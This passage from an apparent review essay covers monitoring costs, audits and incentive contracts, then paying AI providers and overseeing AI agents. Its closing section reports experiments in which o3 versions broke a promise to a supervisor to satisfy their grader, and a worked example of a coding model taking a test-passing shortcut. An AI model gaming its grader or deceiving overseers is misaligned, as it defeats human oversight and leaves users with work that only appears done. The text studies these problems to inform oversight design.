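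Later work offers firmer guarantees for related problems. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a solution in which both sides' strategies remain optimal from every point in the game onward, and gives a procedure that finds it when the rules of the game are fully known and the number of periods is limited. *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Behavioral Economics* shows that human limitations can make the calculation easier. If players are averse to risk and choose imperfectly, much as the worker does in the one-period model, a computer can efficiently find a kind of equilibrium in every game with finitely many periods. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a principal learned by trial and error which of 21 contracts to offer a language model. After 3,000 rounds its choice was close to the theoretical best, but the agent had stopped learning before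 the rounds began, which makes the task much easier than training both sides together.

The simulations by Mu and colleagues also contain no human data. The researchers chose the utility functions for convenience, and one of them, 1 − 1/w, is undefined at zero pay, so the program must treat very low payments differently. They say the method is far from realistic enough to guide real decisions. It also leaves out other human tendencies, such as feeling losses more strongly than gains.

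Evans and Ganesh (2024), in *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call the work seminal but replace its attention cost with a penalty for departing from a prior habit or belief. A program can calculate this penalty directly, without a discriminator, and the penalty can differ from person to person. Their simulated people predicted human choices in several economic experiments better than fully rational ones did. This supports the general approach of adding a cost of thinking to the reward, but it doesn't test the findings about managers.

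Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, point out that a cost based on mutual information ignores how close two actions are. Confusing a wage of 10 with one of 11 counts the same as confusing it with one of 50. In an experiment they looked at, people repeatedly decided how many of 40 tokens to give to a common pool, and most people's average contribution changed by less than 5 tokens in either direction from one round to the next. They propose a cost that grows with the distance between a person's usual actions and the new ones. A manager with such a cost might be slow to change wages, even if she knew exactly what everyone had produced.

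It also matters where the information cost applies. Suppose a bonus depends on whether two yes-or-no facts match, and each fact is equally likely to be true or false. The bonus contains one bit of information about the two facts together and none about either alone. A cost on the final action would count one bit, but if the manager has to read each fact separately, as with the channels in the larger simulation, the cost would count two. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) gives this kind of hidden dependence as a reason a single cost on the final action is not enough. Managers who infer ability from output and effort face a similar problem, so a single cost could change how much attention they choose to give each measure.

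Research combining contracts with learning programs has grown since 2022, according to *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), but some recent simulations of AI agents leave out the principal's choice of how much to observe. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) sets the strength of verification in advance and studies its effects. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) keeps the payment rule fixed and tests whether language models will gather costly information that mainly helps a teammate.

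## What does evidence from workplaces, audits and experiments show?

The models assume that agents shirk less when they expect the principal to look more closely. Field experiments support this for some workers. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Nagin and colleagues varied how closely an employer monitored its call-centre staff. A significant share of the employees cheated more when monitoring fell, but many others did not. Employees' responses were related to how well they thought their employer treated them.

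### Audits of village roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Local officials bought the materials and hired the workers, so they could bill for gravel or labour that never went into the road. A project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, officials in 283 randomly chosen villages learned that auditors would certainly come.

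To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what each road had really cost. About 27.7% of the reported spending was missing in villages with the usual audit risk, compared with 19.2% in villages that were certain to be audited. Other analyses put the reduction at 5 to 9 percentage points, and the smallest of these estimates could be due to chance. The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce theft, since theft was not significantly lower where auditors also came during construction than where they came only afterwards.

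Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when officials knew they would be audited, because prosecutions were rare. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but most were missing paperwork. Officials had more to fear from their neighbours, because the auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting. Where the village head faced an election within two years, Olken estimates that an audit reduced missing spending to about 6%. This fits the models in which the incentive depends on how well the principal can detect shirking and how much the agent can lose.

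An audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468, so it was worth promising. But an audit of a finished road rarely produces proof of theft, so a government that had not promised one would have little reason to carry it out, which is the commitment problem of the inspection game.

Officials also seem to have shifted to hiring relatives, which the auditors did not check. About 30% of households had a member with a paid job on the road. Guaranteeing an audit raised that chance by 14 percentage points for relatives of the project's head and by 8 points for relatives of village officials. Olken suggests that these jobs may have been a substitute for theft, but notes that officials who wanted a better road might also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

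### Cleaner air on monitored days

Many American air-quality monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to publish a year ahead. A site costs about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 if it runs daily. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days.

The satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution near these sites on monitored days. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been good. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, and it disappeared when a monitor was retired. Causes other than the schedule seem unlikely, because they would also have to change every sixth day. Local governments may have helped to coordinate the response. In 346 cities and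 metropolitan areas, they were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less on a monitored day than on other days.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found more mixed results for 2014 to 2020. Pollution was about 9% higher on unmonitored days near sites that ran one day in three, but the results for the one-in-six sites that Zou studied were inconclusive. Pollution was also about 4% higher when daily monitors were off, which the published schedule can't explain because those monitors are supposed to run all the time. Local agencies might be switching them off when they expect bad air, although the Office of Inspector General did not find evidence of malicious behaviour at any particular site.

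The EPA agreed to restrict access to the schedule and to screen monitoring sites regularly against other pollution measurements. Restricting access makes inspections harder to predict, which should help for the same reason it would in American nursing homes. The screening uses existing data to find sites that deserve a closer look.

### Cameras that made a new contract possible

Observation has little effect if no reward or penalty depends on what is observed. Seva Mandir, an Indian charity that runs one-teacher village schools, found its teachers absent 44% of the time, despite scolding them and threatening dismissal. In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011) studied what happened when the charity gave cameras to teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped each picture with a tamper-proof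 date and time. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month if they came for fewer than 10 days, and 50 rupees for each additional day. Teachers in 56 comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

Over the next 30 months, unannounced visits found an absence rate of 21% among teachers with cameras and 42% among the others. The cameras and the new pay arrived together, so this comparison can't separate their effects. To separate them, Duflo and colleagues used changes in the incentive during each month to estimate how strongly teachers responded to money. A teacher who had missed most of a month might no longer be able to reach the tenth day, and so had little to gain by coming in until the next month. With the bonus set to zero, their model closely predicted attendance in the comparison schools, so the pay alone could account for the whole difference. But the charity could not have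 paid by the day without the cameras.

*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports a similar result from a field experiment in which students were hired to identify euro coins. Monitoring improved their work only if the penalties for mistakes were harsh. Whatever the penalties, it also made them much less punctual, which nobody was monitoring. They may have resented the checks, like the agents in Falk and Kosfeld's laboratory game, or put their effort into the work that was checked. The Indian teachers did not cut back on other parts of their job. When their schools were open, they were as likely as the comparison teachers to be teaching, and after a year their pupils' test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher.

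### Do contracts change when monitoring gets cheaper?

In these experiments, someone other than the principal usually decided how monitoring would change. Economists have studied American trucking to see which contract a principal chooses when monitoring takes less attention. Onboard computers that record how a driver treats the truck spread through the industry in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A driver who owns his truck pays for the wear, so he has a reason to drive carefully even if nobody is watching. In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), Baker and Hubbard found that driver ownership became less common where the computers came into use, especially on long hauls.

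The theory predicts this. Selling the truck to the driver motivates him without monitoring, much like selling the whole project to a risk-neutral agent. But it also makes him carry risk and gives him bargaining power, so a firm that can easily observe his driving has less reason to sell him the truck. Hubbard (2000) also found that demand for monitoring technology was higher when workers had weaker incentives, as expected if pay and attention are substitutes. But firms chose whether to install the computers, so other differences between them may explain part of both results.

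The trucking studies can't show whether firms respond to cheaper monitoring with finer ratings, as in Li and Yang's model, or with a smaller bonus that is harder to earn, as in Georgiadis and Szentes's. A direct test would change the principal's attention cost by a known amount and record both how closely she then monitors the agent and what pay she offers. Few studies measure both. Olken and Zou each report what monitoring costs, but the principal doesn't redesign the agent's pay in either study. Duflo and colleagues study a new pay scheme but don't vary the cost of observing the teachers.

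Even such a test would have to allow for principals who choose badly, because an odd-looking contract may reflect a principal's errors and not her attention cost. Duflo and colleagues calculate that Seva Mandir could have had the same attendance for 22% less money by paying 75 rupees a day, starting only after 21 days. Mistakes are common in the laboratory too. In *Bounded Rationality in Principal-Agent Relationships* (2017), Erlei and Schenk-Mathes ran six versions of a hidden-effort experiment, and behaviour did not match the standard theory in any of them. A model in which people choose better options more often, but not always, came much closer. Mu and colleagues' simulated worker chooses in the same way.

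### Where villagers and busy managers look

Another part of Olken's experiment provides evidence on how principals divide their attention. Villagers received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the road money, and attendance rose by about 40%. Missing wages for unskilled labour fell from 37% to 18% of the reported amount, though the estimate is imprecise. Missing materials did not fall, and since materials made up most of the cost, total theft hardly changed.

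Villagers had a stronger personal reason to check wages than materials, because someone who discovers that officials billed for his unpaid work may get the money himself, while the benefit of measuring the gravel is shared with the whole village. They do not seem to have been better informed about wages, since their suspicions of corruption were related to overpriced materials but not to missing wages. The invitations also had less effect on missing wages when more of the workers came from other villages and so could not attend. Olken considers this evidence suggestive, partly because the number of outside workers may itself have depended on how corrupt the officials were.

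Lo, Brahm and colleagues (2021), in *Managing with Style*, studied managers who had to divide their time between two equally important kinds of work. At a Japanese retailer, 126 department managers reported how they split their hours and effort between selling and servicing tasks. Those under heavy time pressure concentrated on the tasks in which they had more experience, while those with time to spare concentrated on the tasks in which they had less. Sales managers at a Chilean drinks company, who handled both beer and soft drinks, showed the same pattern.

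Lo and colleagues explain this with a model in which a manager can act on what she learns only if it is precise enough. If she has little time, she learns nothing useful from a brief look at an unfamiliar task, so she does better to focus on the familiar one. With more time, she can learn enough about both, and the unfamiliar task requires more of her time. In Gil and Mondria's model, the principal similarly watches one task when attention is scarce and both when it is plentiful, if the returns to attention increase strongly enough.

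The managers rated their own stress and effort, so their answers are less reliable than a direct record of their time. The Chilean company also provided 32 months of sales figures. Managers with more experience in beer sold relatively more beer, but only in the busy hot months. This fits the theory, but experienced managers might simply be better at handling a rush without giving beer more attention.

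### Does attention have a price per bit?

These findings are evidence that monitoring is costly and that people respond to it, but they don't show that the cost is proportional to mutual information. Laboratory experiments can test that, because the experimenter knows exactly what information was available and how much a correct answer was worth.

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed people 100 red and blue balls on a screen. In one experiment, 52 participants had to say whether 49 or 51 of the balls were red, with both equally likely. They could take as long as they liked, so anyone willing to count could always be right. A right answer earned between 5 and 95 points, and each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $40.

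Higher rewards made people more accurate, as any theory of rational inattention requires. For 81% of participants, Dean and Neligh found no significant conflict with the general theory, which doesn't specify a cost function. The version with a fixed cost per bit fit the data much worse. It predicts an accuracy of 1 / (1 + e^(−d/λ)) at reward d, so the accuracy observed at each reward implies a value of λ. The next table applies this formula to the average results.

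| Reward (points) | Accuracy | Implied λ (points per nat) | Predicted accuracy if λ stayed at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 7 | 67% |
| 40 | 71% | 45 | 99.7% |
| 70 | 72% | 73 | over 99.9% |
| 95 | 75% | 86 | over 99.9% |

λ rises twelvefold across the rows, whereas the theory predicts that it stays constant. It rises because people respond far less to higher stakes than the formula predicts. Averages can exaggerate this, since a group in which some people always count and others always guess would hardly respond to rewards at all. But the weak response also appears within individuals. In 221 comparisons of one person's accuracy at two reward levels, accuracy rose significantly less than predicted 66 times and significantly more only 8 times. Caplin and Dean's *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* reported the same weak response from an earlier stage of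 this research.

The result does not mean that attention is fixed. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person with a fixed capacity would always use all of it, so she should be equally accurate at every reward in a task like this one. The paper reanalyses several experiments and rejects fixed capacity for judging the colours of balls, counting balls and recognising shapes. It could not reject fixed capacity for judging the size of an angle, perhaps because looking harder at an angle doesn't help much. A principal's attention may likewise respond to incentives when she reads a long file, but not when she judges something at a glance.

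People aren't simply making random errors, either. Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments, with 28 participants, offered a safe option worth 50 points and a risky one worth slightly more than that in one state and less in the other. Few people tried to find out which state they were in. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, worth 100 points in the state where the risky option was bad and nothing in the other. This made it worth looking at the balls to find out the state, and people who looked often discovered that the original risky option was the best choice. Participants chose it 56% of the time in its good state, up from 28%. If they had kept the same information and only chosen with some random error, a new option could only have drawn choices away from the old ones.

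A model with a per-bit cost of attention also ignores how similar two things look. If a right answer is always worth the same, the model predicts the same accuracy whether there are 51 red balls or 60. In an experiment with 23 participants, however, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from the dividing line. A manager may therefore make most of her mistakes on borderline work because it is harder to judge, even if she has as much to lose from other mistakes.

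In the published version, *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2023) conclude that the data best fit a more general cost that responds more flexibly to incentives and makes some states harder to tell apart than others. By contrast, Civelli, Deck and colleagues (2018), in *Rationally Inattentive Consumer*, found that people's choices were largely in line with rational inattention when they decided how much to consume while uncertain of their income and could reduce that uncertainty with mental effort. But people counting balls repeat the task and can study it as closely as they like, which is close to the conditions in which Maćkowiak and colleagues expect the per-bit price to work.

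These failures matter more for some results about principals than for others. The result that the agent's rent rises and then falls assumes only that the cost of attention increases with accuracy. But the claim that doubling the stakes would raise a principal's accuracy from 90% to almost 99% depends on the formula that failed.

The effect of prior beliefs is less clear. Under the per-bit price, a principal who is already sure enough that the agent worked should stop looking. Dean and Neligh tested the corresponding prediction on 54 people by changing the odds that one answer was right. They used each person's choices at even odds to estimate how sure that person became after looking. The model predicts that anyone who became less than 85% sure will stop looking when one answer is 85% likely from the start, and will give that answer every time. Of the people who should have stopped, 29% gave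 the likely answer in all 50 rounds, compared with 13% of those who should have kept looking. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the other 71% of those who should have stopped gave the unlikely answer at least once. If they did so because they were still looking, and principals behave the same way, an agent with a very good record has more reason to keep working than the per-bit model implies.

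## How should an AI provider be paid when its work is costly to check?

A company that buys answers or computer code from an AI provider is a principal, and the provider is its agent. The buyer picks a model by name and gets text back, but can't see which model wrote it or how much computation it took. The provider pays for that computation, so it gains by secretly using a cheaper model or by stopping the model early. The buyer could check every answer, but it delegated the work to save that effort.

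### Why payment per token rewards the wrong thing

Providers commonly charge a fixed price per *token* (a word or piece of a word), so the buyer's payment depends on the amount of text, which the provider controls, and not on its quality. Suppose a good model costs the provider 6 per million tokens and a weak one costs 1. If the buyer pays 10 for the good model and can't tell the two apart, the provider earns 4 per million tokens by supplying the good model and 9 by secretly supplying the weak one. Either way, it earns more when the answers are longer.

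*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tests five ways a provider could secretly lengthen its models' answers. All five substantially increased the billed text while leaving the answers about as useful, so a buyer might never notice. A provider can also overcount tokens, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a provider can report a split with extra tokens without raising suspicion. It proposes charging per character, which removes the reason to overcount, but the provider still earns more from longer answers and spends less by running a weaker model. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) instead relies on a trusted outside auditor who can see how likely the model was to produce each token.

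Payment per token protects the provider from jobs that turn out larger than expected. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the token use of AI coding agents varies widely and is hard to predict, and says usage-based pricing will likely remain the most practical option until predictions improve. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue for paying by results instead. They say current AI pricing is arguably an inferior early practice that became the industry norm.

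### Can the buyer tell which model answered?

Some evidence suggests that unofficial resellers substitute other models for the ones they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eight well-known models on each of three services that resell access to them. Of these 24 combinations of model and service, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% when the researchers bought access from Google and about 37% through the resellers. Fingerprints are only probabilistic evidence, and technical faults can also lower scores, so the results don't prove fraud. They also aren't evidence about official providers.

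A provider that cheats carefully is harder to catch. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained programs to tell a model's text from that of a compressed version, which costs less to run. The programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Standard test questions don't help much either, because a provider can recognise them and send only those to the real model. A provider can also substitute only some of the answers. When a fifth of the answers came from a compressed model, a statistical comparison of the outputs did no better than chance.

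Cai and colleagues found stronger evidence in the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, but the provider can withhold them, and the buyer needs her own copy of the model for comparison. They consider the most robust solution to be secure hardware that certifies which model is running. In their test it slowed a busy server by less than 3%, but the provider has to agree to install it.

*API-TAIL* (2026) makes partial substitution easier to detect from text alone. Honest providers use different settings, such as how randomly the model chooses its words, which tend to shift all the answers together. The test estimates and removes this shift, then counts the answers that still look very unlikely to have come from the promised model. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and it flagged honest services no more than 7% of the time.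 But in one test setting, it never detected substitution with the previous version of the same model. The auditor needs a copy of the promised model, so the test can't be used on private models.

### Paying for quality when checking it is costly

The buyer can pay for good answers instead of checking which model the provider used, but judging the answers also takes attention. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, by Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, models a buyer who gets a rough signal for free, such as the length of an answer, and can add a costly evaluation, such as a human judgement. The contract states in advance which signals lead to an evaluation, what she pays without one, and what she pays for each evaluation result. No payment can be negative.

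In the simplest example, the provider can use a bad model at no cost or a good one at a cost of 1. A good answer is worth 2 to the buyer and a bad one nothing. The first signal is always the same and therefore uninformative, but an inspection costing 1 reveals the answer's quality. To get a good answer, she has to inspect it and pay 1 if it is good, which leaves her 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. If she neither inspects nor pays, she gets a bad answer and also ends up with 0. Cooperation would create a surplus of 1, but the inspection uses up all of it. If she could see quality for free, she would pay 1 for a good answer and keep the other 1.

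Random inspections seem to solve the problem, by the familiar argument for rare inspections with large stakes. But then no contract is optimal, because an even rarer inspection with a larger payment is always better. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues show that either of two restrictions guarantees that an optimal contract exists:

- The buyer cannot commit to a probability of inspection.
- The payment after an inspection cannot exceed the payment for the same first signal without one.

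If the buyer cannot commit to inspecting, she needs a reason to inspect work that she expects to be good. The contract provides that reason by making the payment she owes without an inspection equal to the inspection cost plus the payment she expects to owe after inspecting. She is then indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so the provider can believe that she will sometimes inspect. In the earlier inspection game, the wage was the same whether or not she inspected, so an inspection could be worthwhile only if the provider sometimes shirked.

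Random inspection doesn't help in the simple example under either restriction. Under the second, if the buyer inspected half the answers, she would have to pay 2 for every answer unless an inspection showed it was bad. Including inspections, each answer would cost her 2.5, more than a good answer is worth.

Random inspection does help in another of their examples, where a good model costs the provider 1 and passes each of two independent tests 60% of the time. The first test is free and the second costs the buyer 1. The provider also has two free models. One does as well as the good model on the first test, and the other does as well on the second. If the buyer always runs the second test after a pass on the first, her expected cost is 6.6. If she runs it at random, her expected cost falls to 6.315 under the first restriction and 6.375 under the second, a saving of 3% to 4%.

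### Which contracts can the buyer compute?

Once the buyer has decided which first signals to follow up, a computer can quickly find the best payments. Choosing the signals is harder, because 20 possible signals allow about a million combinations. But Saig, Garbuz and colleagues prove that the buyer never needs to follow up more signals than the provider has models. With three models and 20 signals, that leaves 1,351 combinations.

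The problem is therefore manageable when the provider has few models, when the evaluations have few possible results, or when the buyer wants the most expensive model and the two evaluations are independent for any given model. In the last case, she needs to pay for at most one first signal and one inspection result.

With many models and related evaluations, the buyer's problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. For example, the provider may have many shortcuts, each visible only if the buyer inspects one of two particular signals. She then has to find the smallest set of signals that exposes every shortcut, which is the minimum vertex cover problem, known to be NP-hard. Even guaranteeing her a fixed fraction of the best payoff, however small, is NP-hard.

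These results assume that high scores are stronger evidence of expensive models than low scores are. Without that assumption, finding the best contract can be NP-hard even when the evaluations are independent and every inspection costs the same.

### Short answers and software tests

Saig, Garbuz and colleagues applied their method to AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts with answers from many models. The provider chooses among three OpenAI models. The first signal is whether an answer has at least 250 characters. The buyer can pay $0.30 to have a person compare the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. An answer that wins is worth $2 to her.

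| Model | Provider's cost per answer | Share of answers that are short | Short answers that win | Average value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $0.0003 | 21% | 22% | $0.17 |
| GPT-4o Mini | $0.0003 | 10% | 39% | $0.88 |
| GPT-4o | $0.0047 | 11% | 46% | $1.08 |

Under the best contract, the buyer inspects only short answers. She pays $0.47 for one that wins, nothing for one that loses, and $0.03 for any long answer. The provider uses GPT-4o, and the buyer keeps $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best non-adaptive contract.

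The buyer could not get the provider to use GPT-4o by basing pay on length alone. If she paid more for short answers, the provider would earn more from GPT-3.5 Turbo than from GPT-4o, and if she paid more for long ones, it would earn more from GPT-4o Mini. She can distinguish the models well enough by inspecting the short answers, and since few answers are short, this costs her about $0.03 per answer on average. The provider expects to receive about $0.05 for an answer that costs it half a cent, so most of its pay is rent.

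The contract depends on the provider not changing how its models write. If the provider told GPT-4o to keep every answer below 250 characters, and 46% of them still won, it would receive about $0.22 per answer instead of $0.05. The buyer would have to inspect every answer and would keep only about $0.40. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues acknowledge that providers could exploit length this way, and note that some other evaluations, such as software tests, are harder to manipulate.

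The figures are partly dated because the three models come from 2023 and 2024 and newer ones have overtaken them. The $2 value is a rough assumption. The advantage over non-adaptive contracts remains under fivefold changes in the inspection cost, but it disappears if a winning answer is worth too little to justify inspections.

A second study uses SWE-bench, a set of software bugs with tests that a correct repair has to pass. The buyer wants the provider to use GPT-5, the most successful of six OpenAI models. She runs two tests and can then run eight more. If tests cost little, she runs the extra eight only when the first two both pass. If tests cost more, she runs the extra eight only when the first two both fail, and if they cost more still, she never runs the extra eight.

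The middle policy resembles Dye's rule of inspecting poor output, but the first policy reverses it. The provider here is risk-neutral, so when tests are cheap, the buyer pays least on average by paying only when all ten tests pass, the strongest evidence of GPT-5. At GPT-5's success rate of 65%, the first two tests both pass about 42% of the time and both fail about 12% of the time. Following up failures therefore takes fewer tests, which is probably why the policy switches when tests cost more.

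Paying only for a perfect score would require a bonus of about 16,000, given the study's costs of 140 for using GPT-5 and 18 for using GPT-5 mini. A provider using GPT-5 would earn that bonus only 1.3% of the time. This scheme would not work if pay were capped or the provider were risk-averse. The study also assumes that the buyer wants GPT-5, although GPT-5 mini does almost as well, succeeding 59.8% of the time, at about an eighth of the cost.

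Selective inspection can help or hurt the provider. In the AlpacaEval study, the provider gains because the buyer would not pay for GPT-4o without inspections. In the SWE-bench study, the provider's rent generally falls as the second set of tests gets larger and gives better evidence.

### What share of the value should the provider get?

A provider can also save money by giving a good model too little computation. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson let it choose both the model and the number of tokens x that the model may use on a task. The model's accuracy is

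M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the highest accuracy it can reach and k measures how quickly it gets there. The buyer can see the quality of the result and pays the provider a share α of its value.

The provider won't use a model that costs c per token unless its share is above

τ = c / (Mk).

The provider buys more tokens as the share rises, because each gain in accuracy is worth more to it. If the provider had only one model, the buyer would do best to offer a share of √τ. With two models, there is often a share above √τ at which the provider suddenly switches from the cheaper model to the better one.

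Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to six small public models on mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, allowing for the tokens a model uses before it can produce any correct answer. For two versions of Llama 3.2 on the mathematics problems, they estimated that the provider switches from the smaller model to the larger one at a share of about 37%. According to the fitted curves, a provider with a slightly lower share uses the smaller model for about 690 tokens per problem and gets 47% right. With a slightly higher share, it uses the larger model for about 590 tokens and gets 70% right. Because the larger model gives better answers with fewer tokens, the token count would be a poor guide to quality.

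If the provider had only the larger model, the buyer would offer 23%. But at 23% the provider prefers to use the smaller model, so she has to offer 37% to get the larger one. If each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1, the higher offer leaves her with 44.6 instead of 49.0. This is still better for her than paying 14% for the smaller model, which would leave her with 37.2.

A program that learned to play the provider by trial and error switched at 41%, and for most of the other pairs of models its switching point was also within about 15% of the prediction. But Sreenivas and Larson chose the token costs, in most cases so that a switch would occur. Their tests therefore support the predictions about the provider's behaviour at those costs, but don't show that market prices would lead to a switch. For one pair, the provider would have needed 133% of the value to use the better model, so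 no share would have been enough.

An appendix adds a fixed cost for checking the quality of each result. This cost does not change the best share for either model, since the buyer pays it whatever share she offers. It can still affect whether she hires the provider and which model she chooses. In the Llama example, she would stop hiring the provider if each check cost more than 44.6, and she would choose the smaller model if the larger one's answers cost at least 7.4 more to check. In the earlier economic models, a higher attention cost led the principal to watch less and pay more, but here the buyer can't choose a less accurate check or check less often. Sreenivas and Larson leave random checks for future work.

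### Inspecting the model instead of the answer

Ezra and colleagues study a principal who can inspect the agent's action itself, which for an AI provider could mean finding out which model it used. In their example with three levels of effort, the principal keeps 0.5 without inspections and would keep 0.65 in the first best. Suppose the three levels are three models, and the principal can pay 0.1 to check whether the provider used the best one. If she always checks, she can lower the bonus for success from 0.5 to 0.35 and keep 0.55.

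Random checks do better. The buyer can withhold the bonus if she catches the provider using another model, but she cannot pay extra after a good inspection, which rules out very rare checks with huge bonuses. She does best to check a third of the time and offer a bonus of 0.375. The provider then expects to earn 0.025 whichever model it uses, so it is willing to use the best one, and she keeps about 0.592. (Ezra and colleagues give a higher figure of 0.607, with a bonus of 0.35 and a check three times in seven, but the provider would then earn more by using the worst model.)

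Inspecting the model can be much cheaper than judging its answers. The 200 requests in an *API-TAIL* audit cost less than $0.16, plus a few minutes of computing, while a human judgement of one AlpacaEval answer costs $0.30. But an inspection that only identifies the model can't show whether the provider gave it enough computation. A buyer who relied on it would also penalise a provider for switching to a cheaper model that works just as well, though a buyer who pays for quality has no reason to prevent that switch.

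Inspecting the provider's conduct is more useful when the results rarely reveal a problem. In *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023), the provider decides how much effort to make and whether to take a costly safety measure. An inspection reveals only whether it took the measure. Without the measure, harm may occur, and the buyer pays nothing if it does or if an inspection finds the measure missing. Suppose the measure costs the provider 1 and the chance of harm without it is 5%. With no inspections, the buyer has to pay at least 20 to make the measure worthwhile for the provider. If the work is worth less than 20 to the buyer, even paying the provider its full value would not be enough to make the provider take the measure.

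With inspections, the buyer can pay 4 and inspect 21% of the time, or pay 2 and inspect 47% of the time. Paying 2 is best when an inspection costs 3.8, and paying 4 is best when it costs 15.2. Fallah and Jordan prove that in their model, when inspections become more expensive, the buyer always inspects no more often and pays at least as much. If the safety measure becomes more expensive, she also pays at least as much, but she may inspect more or less often, because the higher pay gives the provider more to lose.

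A buyer with several providers and few inspectors may choose not to inspect the providers that are harder to inspect, even if they are otherwise identical to the rest. She has to pay them more instead, so a provider can gain by making its safety practices harder to inspect.

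## What does scarce human attention mean for overseeing AI agents?

An AI provider is a company that wants to earn money, so a contract can motivate it. The AI system itself has no wage to lose and no other job to take, and its owner pays for the computation it uses. The principal, here the person or organisation that checks the system's work, can influence it only through training rewards, instructions, and the decision to keep or replace it.

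In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. But a version of the principal-agent problem remains, because designers may reward the wrong thing, or the agent may find a way to score well without doing what the designers wanted.

### Do AI systems respond to incentives?

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* reports an experiment with two language models and 60 office tasks, such as finding a meeting time that suits several calendars. Half of the prompts stated that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on success. A model completed 90% of the tasks with an ordinary prompt and 87% with the bonus prompt, a difference that chance could easily explain.

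The experiment could hardly have found an improvement, though, because the model almost always succeeded at three of the four kinds of task. Only the 15 scheduling tasks were hard enough that a bonus might have helped. Each task ran once per condition, and the bonus was only described in the prompt. In another part of the experiment, the more valuable tasks went to a stronger model with a larger computation budget, and any task that failed a check got a second try. Success rose to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. The paper treats such allocations as incentives, but a stronger model with a second try would do better even if incentives had no effect on it.

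*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found a strong response to a different kind of incentive. The researchers studied versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of its reinforcement learning. They changed what each version had learned about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, and measured whether its behaviour changed.

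To do this, they trained two copies of the same version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it. For a version from late in training, the copy trained on the first set broke its promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

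The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's wishes and someone else's. If they had described only the grader's wishes, a model that wanted to please its users might have inferred that users shared them. Højmark and colleagues also tested neutral preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership as training went on, while its choices between users and leadership changed much less.

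The results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it has learned about the grader, but they don't show how often a released model would side with its grader. These versions of o3 had no safety training, and most of the tests involved coding. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was small and the evidence was mixed.

The two studies are compatible. A promised bonus is supposed to make an agent work harder, but a language model may have no effort to hold back. Højmark and colleagues instead tested what the model aims for when two parties want different things. The incentive problem with an AI system may therefore be less about whether the system shirks than about whose approval it pursues.

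### Training rewards only what the grader examines

A grader is usually a program, but people have to decide what it checks and supply the examples and tests it relies on. Their attention limits what training can teach. If two behaviours look the same to the grader, they earn the same average reward, and training cannot favour the better one. If they look different, the gap between their average rewards is at most

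(range of possible rewards) × (total variation distance between what the grader sees).

This is the earlier ceiling on a bonus, with training rewards in place of money.

Suppose a coding system can either fix a bug or take a shortcut that can pass the tests without fixing it. The honest fix passes 60% of the time and the shortcut 90%, and each passing answer earns a reward of 1. If the principal only runs the tests, training favours the shortcut. If she also reads a share p of the passing answers and gives no reward for any shortcut she finds, the shortcut earns 0.9(1 − p) on average, while the honest fix still earns 0.6. She therefore has to read more than a third of the passing answers before training favours honest fixes.

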